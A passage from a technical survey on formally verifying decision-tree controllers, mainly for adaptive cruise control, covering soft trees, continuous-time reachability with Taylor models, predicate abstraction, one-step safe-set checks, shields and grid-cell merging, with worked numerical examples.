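where x contains the variables, w their weights, b the threshold and α the steepness. For the question "is d above 27?" with α = 1, a distance of 28 counts as 73% yes and 27% no. The output is a mixture of both branches, and it changes smoothly when the threshold moves.

A tree of soft questions is hard to read, so earlier methods turned it into an ordinary tree after training. They kept only the variable with the largest weight in each question and made the answer a strict yes or no. Paleja and colleagues show that this conversion can lower a soft tree's score from 465 to about −43,500 on the task with the curving lane.

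Their own method, Interpretable Continuous Control Trees, uses strict questions about a single variable throughout training. It treats the questions as soft only when calculating how to change the numbers in the tree. The tree that drives after training is therefore the same one that drove during training.

Each leaf contains a formula instead of a fixed action, for example

acceleration = 0.1 · d − 0.3 · e + 0.5.

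The user decides how many variables a leaf may contain. With fewer variables, the formulas are easier to read but may drive less well.

Paleja and colleagues tested the trees on two standard control exercises and four driving tasks. In the first driving task, the controller steers along a curving lane. In the other three, it controls one car among simulated human drivers, and the goal is to keep traffic flowing steadily. The closest to cruise control is the single-lane ring road, where the car shares the lane with 21 others and the controller sets only its acceleration. The multi-lane ring adds lane changes, and the last task uses a figure-eight road with a crossing in the middle. This table gives the average score over five training runs. For the new trees and the networks, it shows the best of several variants.

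| Policy | Curving lane | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree trained on the network's driving | −359 | 123.2 | 503 | 831 |
| Tree distilled with DAGGER | 395 | 121.5 | 1,249 | 1,114 |
| Best tree with strict questions throughout training | 477 | 121.9 | 1,281 | 1,089 |
| Best network | 478 | 121.8 | 1,240 | 1,104 |

The paper's summary claims gains of up to 33% over the baselines. This figure comes from the multi-lane ring, where the tree scored 1,281 and networks of three different sizes averaged 966, with one very poor result lowering the average. The best network scored 1,240 and the DAGGER tree 1,249, so the gain over either is about 3%. The claim that the trees need 300 to 600 times fewer parameters is based on the largest network, which has 83,458. The best network on this task has 3,266, about 12 times as many as the best tree.

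The more solid result is that trees with 16 leaves drove about as well as networks in all four tasks, without a network as a teacher. Distillation with DAGGER was also competitive, except on the curving lane, and it had the highest score on the figure 8. Paleja and colleagues did not include VIPER in the comparison.

They also write that their trees allow "closed-form verification", which they associate with safety guarantees. They support this with earlier results but do not prove a safety property for any of the driving trees. In one of those results, a program can verify the robustness of similar trees in time proportional to their size, but this covers only the controller, not the car.

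Suppose the leaf containing the formula above applies at distances from 5 to 15 and at speeds of Ego from 8 to 14. A linear formula takes its largest value at a corner of this region, here at d = 15 and e = 8, where the acceleration is 1.5 − 2.4 + 0.5 = −0.4. This proves that Ego always brakes in this leaf.

But braking at 0.4 may not be enough. Suppose both cars drive at 8 with a distance of 15, and Front brakes at 2. After one second, the distance has shrunk by 0.8 and Ego is 1.6 faster than Front. Even if Ego brakes fully from then on, the distance shrinks by another 9.6 before Front reaches its lowest speed of −6, which leaves 4.6. To find this error, the check has to include the motion of both cars. The bounded formula used for Pong could include this motion, because Ego's next speed is still a weighted sum of the old values when a leaf contains a linear formula.

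Paleja and colleagues also had one of their trees drive one of 14 small robots on a figure-8 track, while a display highlighted the questions and leaves in use. The demonstration shows that people can follow the tree's decisions as they happen, but not that they understand them. A study of whether users can predict and verify the trees' behaviour was still being planned in 2022. Paleja and colleagues concede that nobody knows exactly how a tree's depth and the number of variables in its leaves affect its readability. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2023) later presented the same kind of tree as a method for continuous control in general, including robotics.

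### Explaining the filter instead of the driver

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the learned policy as the driver and uses trees to explain the shield that blocks its unsafe actions. According to the paper, a single tree for a shield is usually too large to explain anything, because a shield allows several actions in many states. The eleven-node cruise tree is small enough only because someone knew the formula for braking. The paper uses a hierarchy of several trees instead of one, and the trees used for explanation are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

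The shield guarantees safety, as the safe strategy did for Stratego's learned controller, so nobody has to prove anything about the network or a copy of it. When both cars are at speed 10 and 39 apart, the network may have learned to accelerate because Front almost never brakes for eight seconds in a row. The shield still blocks acceleration, and an engineer can use a small tree to see why.

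## Following a tree-controlled system through continuous time

A tree distilled from a network needs its own safety proof. The logical formula that Bastani and colleagues give to a solver covers only the moments when the tree makes a decision. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) present what they describe as the first algorithm that also covers the time between decisions. A user supplies the tree, the equations of motion, the control period and a set of starting states, and the algorithm computes a set that contains every state the system can enter. If that set contains no forbidden state, the tree is safe. This method doesn't require the original controller to be safe.

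### What happens between two decisions

Schilling and colleagues illustrate the problem with a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that has to stay inside a corridor. In their sketch, the quadrotor is inside the corridor at every decision but briefly leaves between two of them. A check that covers only the decision times misses this.

The same thing happens to the two cars whose distance dips from 5.4 to 4.9 and recovers within one second. After t seconds, their distance is

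d(t) = 5.4 − 2t + 2t².

Checking d(t) more often would catch this dip but could still miss a shallower one. A proof needs a lower bound on d(t) that holds for every t from 0 to 1.

### One control period at a time

The algorithm follows the tree's decisions from one control period to the next, with sets of states instead of single states:

1. Take a set of states at the start of a period and place it at the top of the tree.
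2. At each question, send the whole set down one branch if all its states give the same answer. Otherwise, cut the set at the question's threshold and send each part down its own branch.
3. When a piece reaches a leaf, apply the leaf's action to it for one control period. Record every state that can occur during the period, and keep the states possible at its end as a new starting set.
4. Repeat this for all new starting sets until the time limit.

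At the end, the program compares the recorded states with the forbidden ones. It can also check whether every run reaches a goal, such as the end of the quadrotor's corridor.

The sets in steps 2 and 3 may include states that never occur, but they never omit one that can. So the tree is safe if the sets contain no forbidden state, but finding one doesn't prove that the tree is unsafe. The solver for discrete steps has an advantage here because it returns a concrete crash that an engineer can replay.

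This algorithm searches forwards from the permitted states and follows only one tree's actions, whereas Tiga searches backwards from the lost states and considers every action Ego could take. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) combines forward and backward searches to repair faulty controllers.

### Distances from 38 to 42

In this control period, worked out by hand, both cars start at speed 10, and the distance d between them is anywhere from 38 to 42. At these speeds, the tree holds the controlled car's speed if d ≤ 39 and accelerates otherwise, so this test splits the set of possible states in two. Front may brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

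| Distance before | Ego | If Front brakes | If Front holds | If Front accelerates | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to 39 | holds | 37 to 38 | 38 to 39 | 39 to 40 | 37 to 40 |
| 39 to 42 | accelerates | 37 to 40 | 38 to 41 | 39 to 42 | 37 to 42 |

The distance never falls below 37 during this second, because the cars start at equal speeds and the gap then changes in only one direction. In the next period, the program continues with Ego at 10 and a distance of 37 to 40, and separately with Ego at 12 and a distance of 37 to 42. In both cases Front's speed is 8, 10 or 12.

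If Ego and Front both hold their speed, they still drive at 10 and are still 38 to 39 apart. The program has already examined these states, so it doesn't have to follow them again.

If the rest of the tree brakes whenever it should, the tree is safe, because accelerating is safe at every distance above 39. But the program could not prove this. It would store the accelerating piece as the interval from 39 to 42, including 39, and accelerating from exactly 39 can eventually bring the distance down to exactly 5, which the safety property forbids. Any rounding error would cause the same false alarm. A tree that accelerates only above 40 keeps the distance at 6 or more in the same situation, leaving some room for error. A method that encloses sets can therefore prove a slightly cautious tree safe more easily than one that accelerates wherever it is safe to do so.

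### Polynomials with a margin of error

For the cars, a short formula gives the exact distance. The equations for a quadrotor or a swinging pole usually have no such solution, so Schilling and colleagues use Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial together with an interval that bounds its error. Their example is the polynomial x² − x + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and an error between −0.5 and 0.5. The polynomial takes values from 0.75 to 3, so the Taylor model covers the range from 0.25 to 3.5.

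A pole's equations of motion include the sine of its angle θ. For angles up to 0.06 radians, sin θ differs from θ by at most 0.000036. A Taylor model can replace sin θ with θ and add this error to its interval. The proof then holds for the true equations, whereas the ten-step proof by Bastani and colleagues holds only for the linear ones.

The polynomial for one control period also contains the time t. The program substitutes the end of the period for t to find the states at the next decision, and the whole interval of times to find a set that includes every state in between. For the two cars at a distance of 5.4, the distance after time t is 5.4 − 2t + 2t², which is 5.4 again at t = 1. Substituting the whole interval from 0 to 1 is less precise. Since −2t lies between −2 and 0, and 2t² lies between 0 and 2, simple interval arithmetic gives a distance between 3.4 and 7.4, although the true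 range is 4.9 to 5.4. Dividing the second into ten parts and treating each one separately raises the lower bound to 4.7.

A polynomial can also preserve the relationship between two quantities. Suppose Front may choose any acceleration b between −2 and 2. In the piece where Ego holds its speed, Front's new speed is 10 + b and the new distance is d + b/2. Both contain the same b, so the distance is larger when Front is faster. The guaranteed Euler method used for the cruise controller in *SOS* keeps only one interval per quantity, here 8 to 12 for Front's speed and 37 to 40 for the distance. These intervals include the combination of speed 12 and distance 37, which is impossible. Front reaches 12 only when b = 2, and the distance is then at least 39.

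Cutting a curved set exactly is difficult, so Schilling and colleagues' program first encloses the set in a box, with one interval for each variable, and then cuts the box. The box loses the relationships between the variables and includes states that never occur. These extra states accumulate from one period to the next (the wrapping effect). Schilling and colleagues identify the cuts as the main source of error. The program can avoid cutting between leaves that contain the same action. It can also divide the starting set into small parts, so that each is more likely to fall entirely on one side of a threshold.

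*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) also follows sets through trees, but only from one decision to the next. Its program offers a choice between boxes and zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with flat sides, such as a slanted parallelogram. Axis-aligned questions split a box exactly into smaller boxes, but a box cannot express a slanted relationship like the one between Front's speed and the distance. Zonotopes can express such relationships, and linear motion turns a zonotope into another zonotope without error. After a cut, though, the piece is usually no longer a zonotope, so the program has to enclose it in a larger one. König and colleagues use boxes where the tree changes its action often and zonotopes where the motion links the variables closely. The two-car model has both features, since its speeds and distance are closely linked and an axis-aligned tree for it has hundreds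 of thresholds.

### A proof without a time limit

A computation that stops after 25 control periods normally proves nothing about the 26th. But if every set of states at the start of a period lies inside sets the program has already followed, later periods cannot reach any new states, and the proof holds for unlimited time. This check replaces the special argument that Bastani and colleagues needed to extend their proof for Pong beyond 40 steps.

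Checking whether one Taylor model lies inside others is hard, but checking boxes is easy. Schilling and colleagues therefore look for repetition only after a cut, when the sets are boxes anyway. This was enough for a cart-pole tree with five nodes:

```
θ ≤ −0.014 ?
├─ yes: push left
└─ no:  ω ≤ −0.201 ?
        ├─ yes: push left
        └─ no:  push right
```

θ is the angle of the pole, and ω is the speed at which the angle changes. Negative values mean the pole leans or falls to the left. The tree chooses an action every 0.02 seconds. The program followed the system for 25 of these periods, or half a second, and showed that the angle stays below 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees). One passage of the paper gives this limit in degrees, but it must be in radians because the starting angles go up to 0.05 radians. The program also found that the angles and angular speeds repeat, so the tree balances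 the pole forever.

The cart's position and speed did not repeat. The proof does not need them, because they affect neither the tree's decisions nor the pole's movement. But the proof does not show that the cart stays on a track of limited length.

Cruise control would have a similar difficulty, because Front can drive away and the distance keeps growing. UPPAAL's model avoids this by storing every distance beyond the sensor's range as the same number. With this limit, the states could repeat for cruise control too.

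### What no program can decide

The repetition may never occur, and no other method works in every case. Schilling and colleagues prove that, for unlimited time, no program can determine for every tree and every system whether all runs reach the goal and avoid the forbidden states. The problem is undecidable even for the simplest kind of motion, in which the tree directly chooses how fast each variable changes and nothing else affects it.

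The proof shows that a tree can imitate a computer program. Consider a program with two counters and numbered lines. Each line can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. Three state variables store the two counters and the current line number. The tree's questions determine which line to run and whether a counter is zero, and the leaf's action updates the variables accordingly. The instruction to stop sets the line number to 0, so the system reaches line 0 exactly when the program stops. Two counters are enough to imitate any computer, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary computer program will stop.

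With a time limit, the problem is decidable for this simple kind of motion and is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but all known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

Neither result rules out a proof for a particular tree, as the cart-pole example shows. The undecidability result also does not apply to the whole-number cruise model with limited speeds and a limited sensor range, because that model has finitely many states and a program can check them all.

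In the worst case, a tree with ℓ leaves cuts every set into ℓ pieces in each period, which leaves ℓᵏ pieces after k periods. For the cart-pole tree, with three leaves and 25 periods, that is about 850 billion pieces. The program still finished in less than a minute, because a set usually lies entirely on one side of each question. In the experience of Schilling and colleagues, the running time depends more on the number of cuts than on the size of the tree.

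### Five trees and four systems

Schilling and colleagues tested the method on trees they had distilled from neural networks. The paper gives two different running times for each tree. The times in its table are averages over ten runs on a laptop, but the paper doesn't explain how the times in the text were measured.

| System | Nodes | Average over ten runs | Time given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
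| Quadrotor | 177 | 84 seconds | 6.5 minutes |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 15 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Acrobot, smaller tree | 7 | 101 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Acrobot, larger tree | 9 | 113 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Mountain car | 9 | 7 seconds | 16 seconds |

The acrobot is a chain of two rods that must swing its free end up to a certain height. The mountain car has an engine too weak to climb a hill directly, so it must first gain speed on the opposite slope. Its model uses discrete time steps, and the program proved that the car reaches the top within 132 steps from any of the starting positions considered, which cover only about 30% of those in the standard version of the task.

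The quadrotor tree makes 30 decisions, one every 0.2 seconds, and chooses among eight actions. Schilling and colleagues trained it on just 500 examples of the network's behaviour, without letting the tree fly during training. The same simple kind of imitation produced a very poor tree for driving along a curving lane. For the quadrotor, the training method doesn't matter, because the proof shows directly that the tree stays in the corridor and reaches the end.

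Other researchers verified the quadrotor's original network in 2019. They had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each, or at least 160 minutes in total. The tree needed no such division, and even the slower of its two times is about 25 times shorter than that total. The two checks used different tools, so the ratio doesn't measure the advantage of trees alone. A network is easier to follow than a tree in one respect, because similar states lead to similar actions in a typical control network and a set can stay in one piece, whereas a tree can switch abruptly from one action to a very different one.

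A tree-controlled system is a special case of a hybrid automaton, a model that combines continuous motion with sudden switches, and tools for hybrid automata already existed. Schilling and colleagues translated their examples into this form and ran JuliaReach, a leading tool, on them. On cart-pole, it completed the first four control periods in 22 seconds, then failed in the fifth, when it first had to cut a set. It also failed at the first cut on the other systems.

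The new program uses JuliaReach's own Taylor models, so the difference must come from how it handles the tree. A general tool treats every possible change of action as a separate transition, and has to test each one and work out when it can happen. The new program considers changes only at the end of a control period, the only time they can happen, and follows only the branches that the current set can reach.

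Schilling and colleagues acknowledge that all four control tasks are fairly simple. They also tried a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down, but could not verify it.

Safety is also hard to prove over longer runs. König and colleagues examined 21 cart-pole trees made with VIPER and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For 20 of the trees, they found runs that failed. One had a nearly perfect average reward and failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states. A thousand test runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing the error, and a proof for the first ten steps did not reveal it.

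These results don't contradict the proof that a tree can balance the pole forever. The trees are different, and König and colleagues also count it as a failure if the cart leaves its track.

When the method finds no proof, it is often unclear whether the tree is unsafe or the method is too imprecise. For 18 other cart-pole trees, König and colleagues took the box of starting states that seemed to lead to the first failure, divided it into 16 smaller boxes and followed each one separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes stayed safe beyond the step at which the original box had appeared to fail, so the apparent failure at that step was a false alarm. Following more boxes takes more computation, though, and many of their cart-pole checks ended because the program ran out of memory.

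### Adding a driver whom nobody controls

Schilling and colleagues did not test cruise control. In their model, the current state and the tree's action fully determine the next state. In cruise control, the next state also depends on Front, so the equations need an additional, uncertain input.

Taylor models could handle this. At the start of each period, the program could introduce a variable b for Front's acceleration, let it take any value from −2 to 2, and keep it constant until the next decision. This would cover Front's three possible actions and every acceleration in between.

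The sets would then grow quickly. If Front can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², after t seconds it can be up to t² metres ahead of or behind where it would have been at constant speed. After five seconds that is 25 m each way, enough to cross many of a cruise tree's thresholds. In cart-pole, the tree keeps the sets small by pushing the pole back towards the middle, but a cruise tree can only respond to Front and cannot reduce the uncertainty about what Front will do next.

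The method works only with axis-aligned questions, so it accepts the 987-node cruise tree but not the eleven-node tree, which uses formulas. A possible workaround is to calculate a formula's value beforehand and give it to the tree as another variable, as Schilling and colleagues do with the sines and cosines of the acrobot's angles. But if the calculation cannot be reversed, their program applies each possible action to the whole set instead of cutting the set precisely. This is safe but can cause false alarms.

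### Grouping states by their answers

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that allows uncertain outcomes from the start. Predicate abstraction groups all states by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about them. These questions are part of the safety check and need not appear in the tree. Three questions give at most eight groups, even if there are infinitely many states.

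The program then draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy's chosen action can take at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, no run that begins in a starting group can reach an unsafe group, however long it lasts.

A path of arrows may still be a false alarm. Suppose the groups are "distance above 20", "distance above 5 and up to 20" and "distance at most 5". The distance can drop from 20.5 to 19.5, which gives an arrow from the top group to the middle one. If the distance is 6 and Ego is much faster than Front, Ego will come too close, which gives an arrow from the middle group to the unsafe one. But if Ego starts braking at 19.5, it may never reach 6 at such a high speed. The program then adds a question that separates these two situations, such as whether Ego is much faster than Front,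 and builds the groups again. It repeats this until it has a proof or finds a path that a real run can follow.

Jain and colleagues apply this to tree ensembles, in which several trees each contribute a number for every action and the policy takes the action with the highest total. To decide whether to draw an arrow, the program uses Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles. Veritas accepts only limits on single variables, such as "d is between 5 and 20", but the check also needs conditions that link several variables, such as the equation for the new distance. Jain and colleagues express these conditions as extra trees. In states that violate a condition, these trees penalise an action so heavily that it can never have the highest total.

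They tested ensembles that imitate neural networks on planning tasks, including the storage of aircraft parts at Airbus, and on a small wheeled robot that must not drive into a wall. The ensembles chose almost the same actions as the networks in most tasks and were nearly always faster to verify, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases, the program proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, while the check of the network had not finished after 12 hours. Two general-purpose solvers took at least ten times as long as Veritas on all but the smallest problems. Standard model-checking methods were faster than predicate abstraction on some of the planning tasks, but none of them solved the robot task.

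One of the robot's networks was unsafe, but the ensembles that imitated it were safe because they turned away from the wall at the last step. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged it.

Predicate abstraction would partly suit the two-car model. It allows an action to have several outcomes, so it can represent Front's three choices directly, and the equations for each second are linear, as the method requires. But it models time in discrete steps, so someone would have to check separately that the distance stays above 5 between decisions. An ensemble is also harder to read than a single tree. In these experiments, an ensemble could have up to 30 trees, each with a depth of up to 15, and an engineer would have to add up the trees' numbers to explain a single decision.

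### Where these methods stand

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by whether they give certainty or a probability, whether they examine single decisions or whole runs, and how strong their guarantee is. The survey covers neural-network policies, and its overview includes no method for trees. By its criteria, both the continuous-time algorithm and predicate abstraction give certainty about whole runs. Only one entry in the overview does this for networks, and that method relies on a safety certificate from control theory.

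Most of the listed methods check one decision at a time, for example whether a robot ever chooses to move forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. These methods are the most mature and handle the largest networks, but Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe over a long run. Methods that check whole runs are hard to compare fairly because they have no standard set of test problems. A broader survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), finds that much recent work on learned policies follows sets of states because this scales well, although the early methods often produced sets that were far too large.

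Marzari and colleagues also note that most methods assume known equations of motion. Both tree methods do, so a proof for a cruise tree would still depend on assuming that Front cannot brake harder than 2 m/s². If someone has already computed the safe set under this assumption, checking individual decisions can be enough.

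## Checking a tree against the set of safe states

If we already know the safe set W, we can check a tree by testing whether its next action could take the car out of W. We don't have to follow the tree through whole runs, because W accounts for everything Front might do later. The test doesn't involve the original controller, so it also works for trees that imitate a neural network.

### One second from every safe state

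For each leaf of the tree, a program does the following:

1. Find the states of W that lead to this leaf.
2. Apply the leaf's action to these states for one control period, against every action Front could take. If the leaf allows several actions, do this for each of them.
3. Test whether the distance stays above 5 during the whole period and whether every resulting state is in W.

The tree passes if no leaf fails. States outside W don't count, because no controller could guarantee safety from there.

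Suppose a leaf tells Ego to hold its speed, and both cars drive at 10 with a distance of d. The worst Front can do is brake. One second later, Ego is at 10, Front is at 8 and the distance is d − 1. If both cars then brake down to the lowest speed of −6, the gap shrinks by another

((10 + 6)² − (8 + 6)²) / 4 = (256 − 196) / 4 = 15.

The new state is therefore in W only if d − 1 − 15 > 5, which means d > 21, the threshold found earlier for the original controller. If Front holds its speed or accelerates, Ego is no faster than Front after that second and the gap hasn't shrunk, so these replies are safe.

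The program can check all the speeds and distances in an axis-aligned leaf with one calculation. The leaf is a box, and for the two cars its most dangerous state is the corner with the fastest Ego, the slowest Front and the smallest distance. Suppose Ego holds its speed in a leaf with e ≤ 10, f ≥ 8 and d > 40. With Ego at 10 and Front at 8, holding is safe at any distance above 36, so the whole leaf is safe. If the leaf covered d > 30 instead, the program would report a specific failure, such as Front braking at a distance of 31.

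Step 3 also covers the time between decisions. With even speeds, the distance dips within a second only when Ego is 2 faster and brakes while Front accelerates, which causes the dip of 0.5 described earlier. The dip is harmless from a state in W. Because Front could brake instead, W contains no state in which Ego is 2 faster and the distance is 6 or less. Other systems may have larger dips, so the test is necessary in general.

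### Why one second is enough

The proof is by induction. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the states at successive decisions, and suppose that s₀ is in W. If sₙ is in W, it belongs to some leaf, and the action in that leaf has passed the check. The distance therefore stays above 5 until the next decision, and sₙ₊₁ is in W whatever Front does. So every sₙ is in W, and the distance never falls to 5. The proof covers any number of control periods, unlike a check that follows the car for only ten.

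The argument works for any set of states with distances above 5, as long as the tree keeps the car inside it, so W doesn't have to be the largest safe set or even a correct one. A mistake in computing W may make a safe tree fail the check, but any tree that passes is still safe from every starting state in the set. This guarantee holds only if the program uses the right equations for the one-second step.

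If W is the largest safe set, a failure means that Front can force a violation from at least one state in W when the tree controls Ego. The failure may not matter if Ego never reaches such a state. Suppose a tree always brakes at speeds up to 12 but holds its speed at 14. With both cars at 14 and a distance of 10, holding is unsafe, so the tree fails. But if Ego starts at 12 or less, it never reaches 14. The tree passes if the program replaces W with the states in W where Ego's speed is at most 12. The proof then covers only runs that start in those states.

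### Trees that disagree with the original

A tree can pass the check even if its actions differ from the original controller's. In this example, both cars drive at a speed of 10, and the original controller gives one action at each distance.

| Distance | Safe actions | Original | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | brake | brake | brake | brake |
| 30 | brake, hold | hold | brake | accelerate |
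| 50 | all three | accelerate | hold | accelerate |

Tree A agrees with the original at only one of the three distances, but all its actions are safe. Tree B agrees at two, but its action at the third is unsafe. If Ego accelerates at a distance of 30 while Front brakes, Ego's speed becomes 12, Front's becomes 8 and the distance falls to 28. The gap can then shrink by another 32 even if Ego brakes fully, so the cars may collide. An exact copy of a safe controller is therefore safe, but a high rate of agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

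If the original controller is the most permissive safe one, the one-step check gives the same answer as testing whether the tree takes only allowed actions. That controller allows an action exactly when the car is certain to remain in W, so its table already contains the results of the one-step check. The pure-action rule in effect applies the check while the tree is growing. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, cite the general result that there is only one most permissive safe controller and that it allows every action that any safe controller allows.

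The two checks give different results when the original controller is more cautious than it needs to be, as the controller with the guaranteed Euler method is. If the original allowed holding only above a distance of 25, a tree that holds at 23 would break the original's rules but still pass the one-step check.

### Four cruise controllers put to the test

In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) applied a one-step check to the program code of four cruise controllers. None of them is a decision tree, but the method should also suit a tree written as nested if-statements, since that is program code too. Their model uses the same three variables as the running example, with more realistic values.

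| | Running example | Nenchev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control period | 1 s | 0.2 s |
| Ego's acceleration (m/s²) | −2, 0 or 2 | any value from −4 to 2 |
| Front's acceleration (m/s²) | −2, 0 or 2 | any value from −2 to 1 |
| Speeds | −6 to 14 m/s | 1 to 130 km/h |
| Required distance | above 5 m | 5 to 200 m, and at least 0.8 s at Ego's speed |

They computed the safe set as a polytope, a flat-sided shape described by a list of linear inequalities. The set is controlled invariant, meaning that a suitable controller can keep the system inside it. Ego also has to slow down in bends to keep its grip on the road, so they computed ten sets for different curvatures. In the tightest bend, with a radius of about 7 m, the limit is 26 km/h. The sets have between 79 and 546 inequalities, and each took at most six minutes to compute.

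The check uses CBMC, a bounded model checker for program code. CBMC covers every state in the safe set and every acceleration of Front, and searches for a case in which the controller's output leads out of the set. Nenchev and colleagues note that the running time of earlier checks of this kind generally grew exponentially with the number of time steps, whereas their check needs only one step. CBMC also finds ordinary programming errors, such as numbers that exceed their storage space.

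| Controller | Lines of code | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 | counterexample | 3.0 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 15 | counterexample | 5.1 |
| Model predictive | 5,521 | proved safe | 6.1 |
| Neural network | 1,672 | counterexample | 21.4 |

The proportional controller compares Ego's speed with a target speed, which is the driver's chosen speed or the distance divided by 1.8 seconds, whichever is lower. A case where this goes wrong is easy to find. Suppose Ego drives at 20 m/s and Front at 9 m/s, with a distance of 36 m. The target speed is 36/1.8 = 20 m/s, so Ego neither brakes nor accelerates, although it is approaching Front at 11 m/s. If both cars braked fully now, about 6 m would remain between them. If Ego instead held its speed for 0.2 seconds before braking, while Front braked immediately, only about 2 m would remain, so Ego would have left the safe set.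 In all the counterexamples that Nenchev and colleagues found, Ego likewise brakes too little while Front brakes as hard as it can.

The Intelligent Driver Model is a single formula that also takes Front's speed into account. The model predictive controller plans five steps ahead and chooses the best plan that keeps speed and distance within their limits. Its code contains 348 linear formulas, each for a different region of states, so it resembles a tree with a formula in every leaf.

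The neural network has only 30 neurons in its hidden layer, but CBMC could not finish checking it within an hour. Nenchev and colleagues therefore used CBMC to run the real network on two chosen states, and to check the surrounding code with a three-neuron network substituted for the real one. They then checked the real network with Marabou, a program for checking neural networks, which found a counterexample in about a minute.

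The proof for the model predictive controller rests on several assumptions:

- Front never brakes harder than 2 m/s², while Ego can brake at 4 m/s².
- The sensors are perfect, and the engine and brakes carry out every command as the model predicts.
- The driver has set a speed of 130 km/h and a time gap of 1.8 seconds.
- Ego knows Front's acceleration during the coming control period.

The first assumption is weak for a real road. Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, 17 m apart, which the model counts as safe. If Front makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m. Ego then has 42 m in which to stop but needs 50 m, so it hits Front.

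The last assumption gives the model predictive controller an advantage, since in the running example Ego has to choose before Front does. Nenchev and colleagues attribute the controller's success largely to this extra information and to its design, which includes the model and the safety limits.

They also write that their proof holds in continuous time because their equations are exact. But the equations are exact only at the times when the controller makes a decision, and the distance can dip between decisions. The dip is at most (1 + 4) · 0.2² / 8 = 0.025 m, so an extra margin of 2.5 cm in the safe set would account for it.

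### Shields and platoons

A shield uses the safe set while the car is driving. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) describe a post-shield, which checks each action before it takes effect and replaces it if it is unsafe, and a pre-shield, which gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. They compute shields by solving a game with UPPAAL Tiga, which makes the shields correct by construction within the model. They tested post-shields on a platoon of cars. A post-shield that blocks only unsafe actions would never replace an action chosen by a tree that has passed the one-step check.

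Many systems are too complicated for an exact solution of the game. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) approximates the solution on a grid, and cruise control is one of its examples. Its sampling method, which Uppaal Coshy later automated, simulates one control period from a few points in each grid cell.

With cells of width 1, about 190,000 in total, the method found no way to keep the car safe from its starting state. A coarse grid makes the method too cautious because the game's state includes only the car's cell, not its position within the cell, so each second can begin at the cell's worst point. With cells half as wide, about 1.5 million in total, the method produced a usable shield in 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of points per cell. The car had no unsafe runs in tests with this shield, which puts the probability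 of failure below 0.0005% per run at 99% confidence.

The experiment also shows that the car drives better when the program learns with the shield in place than when the shield is added after training. When Brorholt and colleagues added the shield only after training, the cost averaged 11,371 and the shield intervened 13.5 times on average. Learning with the shield in place lowered the cost by 39%, to 6,912. A lower cost means that Ego follows Front more closely. When the shield was added after training, choosing its replacement actions more cleverly reduced the cost by only about 5%. These results support Stratego's approach of learning within the safe strategy.

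In their 2024 paper on several controllers acting at once, Brorholt and colleagues extend shields to platoons of cars. One shield for ten cars would have to cover ten speeds and nine distances, so they give each car its own shield, based only on its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. This reduces the computing time from hours to seconds.

This fails at first, because a car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it. In the model, both cars in a collision come to a standstill, and a damaged car can no longer avoid the car ahead. Each shield therefore assumes that the car behind keeps its distance, and that car's own shield guarantees it. Likewise, if a tree passes the one-step check against every possible Front, it also passes when a copy of the tree drives Front, so one check is enough for a platoon of identical cars.

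The platoon model also requires every distance to stay below 200, which changes the safe set. In the running example with both cars at 10, braking would then be safe only below a distance of 190. If Ego brakes for one second while Front accelerates, the gap grows by 2, then by another 8 before Ego can match Front's top speed of 14. The three-node tree, which always brakes, would fail this check. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar platoon of three cars, whose gaps must stay between 0 and 20.

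### Merging cells into a smaller tree

A grid of a million cells is as unreadable as the original controller's table. In Uppaal Coshy, Brorholt and colleagues therefore merge neighbouring cells into larger boxes with an algorithm called CAAP. CAAP starts with the lowest cell that it has not yet assigned to a box. It then extends this cell upwards, one step at a time, in a randomly chosen dimension. A step is legal only if it obeys three rules:

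1. All cells in the new box must have the same set of allowed actions.
2. The new box must not overlap with a box that is already finished.
3. If the new box takes part of another existing box, the rest of that box must still be a single box.

When no dimension allows another step, the box is finished and CAAP moves on to the next free cell.

This example uses 18 cells of the cruise controller, with both cars at the same speed. B means Ego may only brake, and H means it may brake or hold. The numbers show the order in which CAAP builds the boxes.

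| | d = 20 | d = 21 | d = 22 | d = 23 | d = 24 | d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 8 | H1 | H1 | H1 | H1 | H1 | H1 |
| Both at 10 | B2 | B2 | H3 | H3 | H3 | H3 |
| Both at 12 | B2 | B2 | B4 | B4 | H5 | H5 |

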